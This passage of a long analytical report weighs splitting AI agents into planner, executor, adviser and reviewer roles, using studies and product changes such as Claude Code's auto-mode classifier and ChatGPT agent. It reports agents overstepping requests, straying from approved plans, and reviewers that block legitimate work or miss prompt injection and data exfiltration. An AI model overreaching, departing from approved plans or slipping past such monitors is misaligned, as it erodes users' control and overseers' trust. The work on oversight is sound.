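However, a new session does not give the model different knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer instead of a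 different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

Song's experiment is small, and even the best pair of reviewers missed more than 40% of the errors. Starting a new session improved the scores only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. This seems to conflict with the findings of Khullar and colleagues, but they tested whether a model would excuse an action it had taken, while Song measured how many planted errors a model could find in a document. None of Song's records for the same-model reviews contain the model's raw output, so that part of the comparison deserves less weight.

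Models from different companies often share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

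These results count against the common advice to use a reviewer from a different company, but they don't refute it. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, so two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer than they would be on a database change. Code from two models can also fail the same test because of different defects. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recommends manual inspection because a test result doesn't reveal which defect produced it. A different model is still probably a better reviewer than a second copy of the proposer, provided it is about as capable.

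The most discouraging evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which ten current models reviewed finished code, some of it their own. Half of the 2,180 programs each model reviewed were wrong. Although the models could write and run their own tests, on average they gave the right verdict 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Seven lenient models, including four Claude models and GLM-5.3, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while three strict models from OpenAI rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

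PostgresAI's two faulty reviewers were also either too trusting or too suspicious. GLM-5.3 was too lenient in both studies. But a reviewer's strictness may depend on the evidence as well as the model, since the Claude models were lenient about code while Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked nearly every database change.

The contrast with PostgresAI's overall results suggests that the source of the evidence matters more than the number of models. The code reviewers had only the request, the program and whatever tests they thought of, and those tests often missed the fault. PostgresAI's Auditor could see what happened when the change ran on a clone. Another of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments also supports this. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last, and the agents completed 51% of the chains. When an outside check flagged each failed request and the agents had one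 chance to repair it, they completed 59%.

Telling the agent which test had failed helped more than repeating that something was wrong. For two of the models, naming the test once helped about as much as rejecting the change three times without details. A reviewer that sends a change back should therefore include its evidence. These checks used the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, but few organisations have such reliable tests for each new request.

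### Working out whether a division pays

Whether these controls are worth having depends on how often an agent would otherwise do harm. Let *h* be the share of proposed changes that would do harm, *b* the share of those that the division blocks, and *L* the average loss when a harmful change goes through. For each proposed change, the division saves *h·b·L* on average. It also refuses a share *f* of the harmless changes, each at a cost of *v* in delay and rework, and it spends *c* on reviewing every change. The division pays for itself when

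*h·b·L* > (1 − *h*)·*f·v* + *c*

PostgresAI's replay provides three of these numbers. Of the 391 changes, 13 were harmful, so *h* is 13/391, or about 3.3%. The division blocked 12 of the 13, so *b* is 12/13. It also blocked one of the other 378, so *f* is 1/378 if that change was harmless. With these values, the division is worthwhile when *L* exceeds about 0.08*v* + 33*c*. The loss from a harmful change has to exceed roughly 33 times the cost of a review, plus a small allowance for the rare false denial.

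PostgresAI chose tasks in which a valid command could break a live system, but real database work includes many routine changes, so the benchmark's harm rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. If only one change in a thousand would do harm, and *b* and *f* stayed the same, the threshold for *L* would rise to about 2.9*v* + 1,080*c*, because there would be nearly three false denials and about 1,080 reviews for every harm that the division prevents.

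To illustrate the difference with invented prices, suppose a false denial costs $50 of an engineer's time. Jing's three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, which can stand in for the price of a model's review, although a rehearsal on a clone would cost more. At the benchmark's harm rate, the division saves money if a harmful change costs more than about $11. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, a harmful change has to cost more than about $380. If a person spends $5 of time on each review instead, the thresholds are about $170 and $5,600. An outage at a busy shop could easily cost more than any of these amounts, but a badly worded product description would not.

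When harm is rare, false denials can become the biggest drawback. The final version of Jing's system blocked about 92% of the attacks that direct execution permitted, almost the same share as in PostgresAI's replay, but it also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If one change in a thousand were harmful, *L* would have to exceed about 120*v* for blocking to be worthwhile, before counting the burden of review. A reviewer that rejected half of all correct work, as the strict models in Cuadron and Gupta's study roughly did, would raise that threshold to about 500*v* even if it caught every harmful change.

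The harm done by a false denial also varies. In a further test by Cuadron and Gupta, the outside check wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten. The agents rechecked their work, nearly always left it working, and completed at most two percentage points fewer projects. A false denial therefore does little harm when the agent can recheck its own work. It does far more harm when a customer is waiting for a refund or an engineer has to investigate.

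The formula uses average loss, which doesn't distinguish many small errors from one that ruins the business. A cautious owner might divide the roles to avoid the ruinous error even when the average loss doesn't justify it. The formula also compares the division with no control at all. If a unified agent already works in a sandbox or rehearses its changes, *b* should include only the harm that the additional role prevents, and neither study measured that.

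Reviewing fewer changes can improve the balance more than finding a better reviewer, which supports the rule in L3M that reversible actions need no review. Suppose the shop sends only one change in 20 to the Auditor, including all the harmful ones. The harm rate among the reviewed changes rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the threshold for *L* falls from 2.9*v* + 1,080*c* to about 0.14*v* + 54*c*. The saving depends on how well the shop sorts its changes, because a harmful change that looks routine would reach the live database without review.

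## What dividing the roles costs in task performance

The formula for when to divide the roles accounts for reviews and false denials, but it assumes that a divided agent works as well as a unified one. In experiments, however, dividing an agent has led to anything from heavy losses in performance to clear gains. Much depends on how much information is passed on at the hand-over and whether anything checks the result.

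### One agent against two or three

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared three designs on the same tasks. In the first, one model planned, acted and kept its own record of the work. In the second, a separate planner and executor shared one memory. The third also made the memory a separate component, which the system consulted only on demand.

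All three designs used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same prompts and tools, on 15 tasks from MCPBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Sompalle tested each design with six different numbers of distractors (irrelevant items added to the task), from 6 to 25.

Every design completed every task, so dividing the roles did not lower the completion rate. The designs did differ in speed and in the quality of their reasoning.

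| Time taken | Single agent | Separate roles, shared memory | Separate roles and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 6 distractors | 71 s | 108 s | 189 s |
| With 25 distractors | 231 s | 244 s | 260 s |
| Increase | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |

With little clutter, the single agent scored higher than the fully divided one on all five measures of reasoning. The largest gaps, on a scale from 0 to 10, were in giving tools the right details (8.08 against 7.12) and choosing suitable tools (7.80 against 6.94). The other three gaps were below 0.3, which means little with 15 tasks. Sompalle suggests that the model uses the raw record of earlier steps as notes. For example, a single agent that has just read an order number can copy it into its next tool call, whereas a divided one needs another component to pass the number on.

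As the number of distractors grew, the single agent slowed down because it reread the whole record at every step. It was still the fastest with 25 distractors, so Sompalle's conclusion that separate roles win at scale is true only of how fast the times grew. If the times kept rising at the same average rates, the fully divided agent would become faster than the single agent at about 31 distractors, which the study did not test.

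*KAIJU* (2026) describes another agent, which did reach such a crossover. It plans all its steps first and then runs independent steps at the same time. Planning made it slower on simple requests but faster on complex ones, though some of the speed gain came from using a cheaper model for the later stages. The planner is given a one-line description of each tool instead of the full specification, which shortens that part of its input by 85%.

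Sompalle calls the middle design an "anti-pattern" that combines the drawbacks of the other two. This explanation is plausible, because a planner that shares the executor's memory still has to read every tool result, and the hand-overs add overhead. However, the published figures don't show that this design was the worst. It came first on none of the five quality measures, but neither did the fully divided agent, and the middle design's times fell between those of the other two. The comparison also used only one model, which is now far behind the best.

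### When only the user can act

Many organisations divide the roles by having the agent advise and a person act. If the shop removed the assistant's access to the payment system, for example, the assistant would have to talk an employee through each refund. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse an agent performs in a similar position.

The test simulates a phone company's support line. A customer has a fault, such as no mobile data, and the agent can look up and change the customer's account. Only the customer, played by another language model, can operate the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. A task is solved if the phone works at the end. In a second condition, there is no customer, and the agent can also operate the phone itself.

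GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks and o4-mini solved 42% when they had to guide a customer. When the same models had all the tools themselves, they solved 18 and 25 percentage points more, respectively. On that basis, working through another party accounts for about 27% of GPT-4.1's failures and 43% of o4-mini's, while the rest occurred even without a customer.

These shares probably overstate the difficulty of giving instructions. When there was no customer, the agent received a written ticket that described the problem and what would count as success, so it also didn't have to find out what was wrong. In 3 of 50 conversations that human reviewers checked, a mistake by the simulated customer prevented the agent from solving the task.

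A third condition gave the agent the correct sequence of steps in advance, so it only had to get the customer to carry out their part. Both models did better, so part of their difficulty had been working out the solution. Long tasks were hard in every condition. When a solution needed more than seven actions, agents working with a customer almost never succeeded, and giving the agent all the tools helped less than it did on short tasks.

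How much performance drops also depends on who has to act. Agents tended to do better with a simulated office worker who used a phone every day than with a retired librarian who found technical terms confusing. The shop's employee issues refunds all day, so she would probably need less guidance than either. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and performance would probably drop less with current ones.

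Even a smaller loss in performance can cost more than a review. Suppose dividing the roles lowered the share of refunds the shop's assistant completed by 18 percentage points, and each failure took $5 of an employee's time to sort out. The extra failures would add $0.90 to the average cost of handling a refund, about four times the $0.22 that a model's decision cost in Jing's tests.

### What a plan leaves out

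A plan can leave out facts the agent found while investigating the task. Suppose the shop's assistant finds that the customer paid for half the kettle with a gift card, so only $20 should go back to her bank card. If the assistant writes "refund $40" in the plan, the executor would have to repeat the investigation to find the mistake.

*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, gives a measured example of such an omission. An agent for a fictional insurer decides whether to approve a claim, deny it, or pass it to a supervisor or the fraud unit. Its instructions include an underwriting manual of about 12,000 tokens. With the full manual, Claude Sonnet 5 decided all ten test claims correctly.

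Lehrburger then condensed the manual into a set of rules and split the work between several copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a Sonnet model that made the final decision. This version got nine of the ten claims right in each of two trials, missing the same claim both times because the condensed rules omitted an exception. It cost 1.9 cents per claim, only slightly less than the cheapest version of the single agent that got every claim right, which cost about 2.2 cents.

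A planner can make up for such gaps if it stays involved after the hand-over. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) tested planner-executor pairs on 84 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. The planner gives the executor a small piece of work, then looks at the result before planning the next piece. Removing the executor's memory of earlier steps made little difference, but removing the planner's memory lowered performance. Pairs with a weak planner and a strong executor also did worse than pairs with a strong planner and a weak executor.

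In this arrangement the executor needs little context because the planner can supply a missing detail in the next instruction. A user who approves a complete plan and hands it over once does not get that benefit. But the planner has to read what the tools return, which weakens the protection against planted text. CaMeL deliberately prevents its planner from reading those results.

Dividing a task among agents seems to hurt performance most when the task's steps constrain one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on the same computing budget. On planning tasks of this kind, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. In web browsing, where agents can explore different pages independently, one kind of team did 9.2% better than the single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single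 agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

This is probably because messages between the agents used up computing budget that a single agent would have spent on the problem. These teams divided the work in several ways, so the figures don't estimate how much performance is lost by separating advice from action. A company willing to spend more on computing might also lose less. But the figures do suggest that a refund that depends on a long chain of conditions is less suited to division than a search for the cheapest courier.

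### Recovering the loss with tests

An executor doesn't need a perfect plan if it can find out that its work is wrong. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to code editing. Its Planner reads the request and the code, then writes a structured plan listing what to change, where to change it and what to leave alone. The Editor receives the plan and the original code, with instructions to apply the changes literally.

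A third agent, the Verifier, then runs the project's tests. If any fail, ordinary software turns the test log into a short report with the name of the failed test, the expected and actual results, and a suggested repair. The Editor gets up to three chances to fix the code.

SAFEdit, which divides the roles, completed 68.6% of 445 editing tasks, and a single agent using the same underlying model completed 60.0%. SAFEdit's repair loop contributed 17.4 percentage points, so its first attempts succeeded only about 51% of the time, almost nine points below the single agent. That comparison is slightly unfair to SAFEdit, because the single agent could also work through several steps before it finished, but SAFEdit's lead still depended on the repair loop.

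A unified agent can also run tests and repair its own code, so the result is better evidence for testing than for separate roles. Separating the roles may still have helped protect working code. Tarshish and colleagues report that the single agents sometimes broke code that had worked before and SAFEdit never did, perhaps because its Editor was told to change as little as possible.

The same tests guided the repairs and determined the score, so they were an unusually good guide. An organisation whose tests cover only part of what users want should expect a smaller gain than SAFEdit's 17 points. Cuadron and Gupta's agents, which had one chance at repair, gained only eight. The kettle refund has no equivalent test, because the shop learns that it paid the wrong amount only after the money has gone.

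### Whether agents follow the plan

A person who approves a plan assumes that the agent will carry it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models did so on web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan and then worked on the task with the plan in its context, but was not forced to follow it. A rule-based program then checked whether the model had taken every planned step in order, allowing other actions in between.

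Agents kept to their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They kept to longer plans less often. On the WebArena browsing tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept to 59% of its plans with four or five steps but 5% of those with more than ten.

The model that wrote each plan also carried it out, so missing information can't explain these departures. Separate components may have further difficulties. *CoDA* (2025) warns that when developers design a planner and an executor separately, the executor may not follow the plans well.

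An agent should sometimes leave its plan, such as when a file it expected to find doesn't exist. The checker was also strict, failing a run for a single skipped or reordered step. The models are well behind the best current ones, which may follow plans more closely.

Still, the result weakens the case for relying on plan approval as a safeguard. The user approves a description of what will happen, and for long plans that description was usually wrong in some respect. The checker also did not count extra actions, so a run counted as faithful could still have included steps the user never saw. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has no rule limiting edits to the files in the plan.

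Software can enforce the plan instead. Oota and colleagues built executors that follow the plan's structure by design, for example by taking one step at a time and revising the remaining steps after each result. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

Some of the larger gain may come from extra attempts. The executor that did best on the household tasks tries several complete plans separately and picks the most promising outcome. That works in a simulated kitchen, but an agent that tried several ways of paying a refund could pay it more than once.

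An executor that follows its plan strictly will also carry out the plan's mistakes. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a system that uses this to imitate students learning to program. One component decides what the student would try next, including mistaken ideas, and another writes the code. The second component can see the existing code and its error messages, but according to the paper, it follows a flawed direction instead of substituting a better fix because its task is only to carry out directions. The shop would not want this behaviour, because its executor could look up the order, see the gift card and still send $40 to the bank card.

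A designer has to choose how much freedom to give the executor. With more freedom, it can correct a bad plan, but the user's approval then covers less of what it does. One compromise is to let the executor stop and report a problem but not choose another action. The user would have to answer the report, but would still have approved every action the executor took.

### A stronger adviser for a cheaper agent

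Dividing the roles can also improve the work. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a tool that lets a cheaper model ask a stronger one for advice. The cheaper model does the whole task and is the only one with tools. When it reaches a difficult decision, it can consult the stronger model, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

This arrangement avoids most of the losses described above. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that the adviser receives the full transcript, including every tool result. Its advice is short, typically 400 to 700 tokens, but the executor keeps its own record of the work, so it still has any details the adviser leaves out.

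Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research questions, and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The pair scored 29% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone but cost 85% less per task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests programming in nine languages, adding the same adviser to Sonnet raised its score by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%.

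The programming test isolates the adviser's effect less well than the research test does. Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone, but with the adviser it had reasoning turned off and received extra instructions about coding, so the saving may come partly from these changes. In the research test, Haiku had reasoning turned off both times and received no such instructions, so the adviser is the most likely reason for the improvement. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in the results.

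The executor also has to ask at the right time. In Anthropic's tests, some executors normally consulted the adviser on their seventh turn or later. When a reminder prompted them to ask on the second turn, performance fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. Anthropic suggests that an early request can come before the executor has gathered enough context, and can replace a later, more useful one.

Anthropic acknowledges that the benefit of an adviser shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's, and Lehrburger found a case in which the adviser wasn't worth the money. On the ten insurance claims, Sonnet 5 at its low reasoning setting with an Opus adviser got eight right in both trials, at an average cost of 6.3 cents per claim. Sonnet 5 at its medium setting without an adviser got all ten right for about 5 cents per claim. Haiku got seven and four claims right in its two trials alone,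 and nine and seven with an adviser, but the pair cost more than twice as much as Sonnet alone.

Lehrburger's explanation is that the cheaper model has to recognise which claims are hard but lacks that kind of judgement. Ten claims and two trials are too few to settle this, and Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and five trials before making a real decision. Even so, a company considering an adviser should first check whether a slightly better single agent would do the job for less money.

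The advisor tool improves an agent's work without limiting what it can do. The executor has all the permissions of a unified agent, decides when to ask for advice and can reject it. Anthropic suggests that developers instruct the executor to consult the adviser before its first state-changing action, but the tool doesn't enforce this. A close variant of the instruction raised Haiku's success rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 percentage points but lowered accuracy on a web research test by about 4 points.

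The tool can also make it harder to inspect what the adviser tells the executor. When Anthropic's newest Opus model is the adviser, its advice is encrypted, so the executor can use it but the developer can't read it. A developer who wants to know what advice came before a bad deletion has to choose an adviser that replies in plain text, such as the older Claude Opus 4.8.

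## Product decisions for a single agent: OpenAI in 2025, Claude Code in 2026

Experiments on task performance mostly leave out the user's work of picking the right tool for each request and answering its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this work as a reason for changing a product. OpenAI merged an agent that acted on websites with one that only researched. Anthropic replaced most of its coding agent's requests for approval with checks by a second model.

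### Why OpenAI merged two agents

Until July 2025, OpenAI offered Operator and deep research as separate tools. Operator could scroll, click and type in a web browser on a remote computer. Deep research read many sources and wrote a report. ChatGPT agent combined the two, so a user could ask for research and then for action in the same conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Operator could use websites but could not analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but it could not use a website's controls to refine its results or read pages that required a login. Many of the requests users gave Operator suited deep research better, so people were asking the agent that acts for something closer to advice.

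OpenAI gives no figure for "many", and it could have dealt with wrong choices by sending each request to the right tool automatically. The point about websites is harder to answer. Suppose the online shop wants to compare couriers using the discounts in its own accounts. A strictly read-only researcher can't do this, because seeing the prices requires logging in, filling in parcel sizes and pressing buttons, and the same clicks could book a delivery.

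The merged agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research. It also used a newer model, so the merger may not explain the whole gain. OpenAI kept the original deep research in the menu for people who wanted longer, more detailed reports, so the merged agent did not fully replace the separate adviser.

### What replaced the division

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained the model to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking another action with effects outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* already required confirmation for such actions. In tests, ChatGPT agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about as often as the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's figure an underestimate because of flaws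 in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These confirmations depended on the model's training, but other safeguards did not. On sensitive sites such as email or a bank, Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. To log in to a site, the user took over the browser and typed the password, which the model never received. The agent could only read data from connected apps such as a calendar. For it to change anything there, the user first had to log in through the browser. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory and limited what the agent could download through its command line.

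Later, users of OpenAI's Atlas browser could run the agent in a logged-out mode, which gave it no access to their accounts without specific approval. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* adds that the agent paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching.

OpenAI acknowledged that the merged agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and users. Its resistance to attack had not clearly improved enough to offset this. One test used planted text to try to make the agent fetch private data and send it elsewhere. The agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 58% for one version of Operator and 75% for the other. It also refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as bank transfers, while the Operator versions refused 92% and 98%. These tests covered the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and pauses used in the product.

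### The product by late 2026

OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent. The help page *ChatGPT agent* gives no reason and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which the company launched in July 2026. The retirement is poor evidence that combining advice and action failed, because Work also combines them. It researches, writes documents, changes files and acts in connected apps.

However, users again see a division. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes a toggle between Chat, for questions and quick help, and Work, for longer tasks. The choice depends mainly on the size of the task, so a user who wants a thorough research report has to choose Work, which has more power to act. Willison called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product".

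At first, Work had less access than the agent it replaced. A user in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login. According to Notebookcheck, Work has been able to sign in since 25 August 2026. A separate model now checks the request for signs of phishing before the user types the password into a secure form. The session stays signed in, so a later task may begin with access the user granted for an earlier one.

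By default, Work's browser asks before it visits a new site and before it takes any action that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that users can let ChatGPT approve sites itself, but the browser still asks before consequential actions. In November, OpenAI added a firmer check for purchases. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a wallet that shows the user the seller, the items and the total. The user authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent never receives the real card details.

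### Auto mode and what its reviewer sees

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file edit and shell command. People who tired of this could turn off the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced, as a research preview, a "middle path" in which a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks risky actions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set another default. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those three plans.

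According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness lets the agent read and search files without classifier review. It also lets the agent edit files in the project folder without that review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests and starting subagents.

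For each decision, the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has proposed. The harness removes the agent's explanations and all tool results. The agent therefore can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion. The classifier also never reads instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. If those instructions lead the agent to try to send the shop's passwords to a website, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this.

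The classifier can't check facts that appear only in the tool results. If a user refers to "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing the alternatives. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. Removing the user's messages made it catch more, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public.

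When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to manual approval. The classifier also checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, because an instruction from the main agent would otherwise look like a request from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion in their attack on linked CaMeL agents.

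### How often the reviewer is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real cases of overstepping and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

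| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false denials but misses more of the harmful actions. At a false-denial rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false denial, which normally means a single retry. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

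In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic writes that the mode is an improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request.

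Few people seem to read approval requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a practice environment. The researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused just six commands that auto mode would have allowed.

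The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode's performance did not change with the length of the session.

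Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the classifier alone.

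Tests by outside companies had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same Claude models with no permission checks at all, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effect.

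The classifier is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act. But because edits to project files are exempt from its checks, it also misses cases where an agent responds to a question by editing the project, as several agents did in Lim and Neo's tests.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic bases its main argument about usability on two figures. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic infers that many users approve individual commands by reflex and examine plans more closely.

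One reason to expect this is that a plan arrives once, often because the user asked for it, whereas permission prompts interrupt other work dozens of times. A plan also describes a goal in ordinary language, and the user is the best judge of whether that goal is right. Judging a command, such as a search through log files, requires technical knowledge, and the command's purpose may be clear only from the steps around it. Rejecting a plan also saves more effort, because Claude has not yet begun the work.

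However, the two figures alone don't show that users read plans more carefully, because a rejection rate depends on both how many proposals deserve rejection and how many of those users catch. Users would reject 3% of commands if 3% were bad and they caught them all, or if 20% were bad and they caught only 15% of those.

A plan also combines many decisions, any of which could be wrong. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would object to at least one step of a 16-step plan about 39% of the time. Users could therefore reject plans at the rate Anthropic reports even if they examined each step no more carefully than a single command.

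Rejecting a plan probably also means something different from rejecting a command. In plan mode, users who don't approve a plan can keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so some rejections may be requests for a better draft. A person who declines a command more often means that it should not run at all. People who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could hide a dangerous step in a plan, as its researchers did with the commands, and count how many users notice.

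Users' efforts to avoid frequent prompts are stronger evidence against them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A prompt that the user has turned off protects nothing, so the case for replacing these prompts with another check is sound even if the 39% figure is weak evidence about scrutiny.

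Keeping plan review as well makes sense, because users evidently engage with plans and only they know what they want. But agents often depart from the plans they write, so plan review can't be the only check. Auto mode leaves the user to judge the plan, because the harness allows the tools for entering and leaving plan mode without consulting the classifier.

### Rules that users write in advance

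A company could also reduce prompts by letting users decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which included sorting email, a trip to the airport and some tasks afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing the trip publicly.

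One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had allowed eight actions in advance and left the other ten, including every action that overreached, for the participant to decide. Before the day began, each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

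| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve every action (95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time.

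The rules determined very little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. In the simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach and no useful work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

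The approval rate was high partly because people who chose "never" for private information were no longer asked about it, which left a more permissive group to answer the prompts. But even when they are counted, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule writers, compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't test that explanation, and participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

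Overreach here means going beyond the day's goals, which isn't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the rule writers still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who had to approve every action.

The study has other limits. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the four broad rules were cruder than those a real product might offer. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result can't show that writing rules caused the weaker protection. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 rule writers.

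The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether people scrutinize prompts more when there are fewer of them. People in the group with a model spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for those who decided everything, but they approved slightly more of the overreach. The model had removed some of the easier decisions, which may explain the extra time. Eighteen prompts are too few to reproduce the fatigue that Anthropic observed after 50.

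In Yan's design, the model only chose which actions to show people, and it chose ten. If it had blocked those ten instead, it would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions. Auto mode blocks an action first, and the agent then either finds a safer method or asks the user for permission.

### A division between actor and reviewer

OpenAI has made a change similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding agent, a feature called Auto-review lets a separate reviewer check actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. It has also extended the feature to important actions in connected tools (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Both companies therefore offer a single agent that researches, plans and acts, while another model can stop it.

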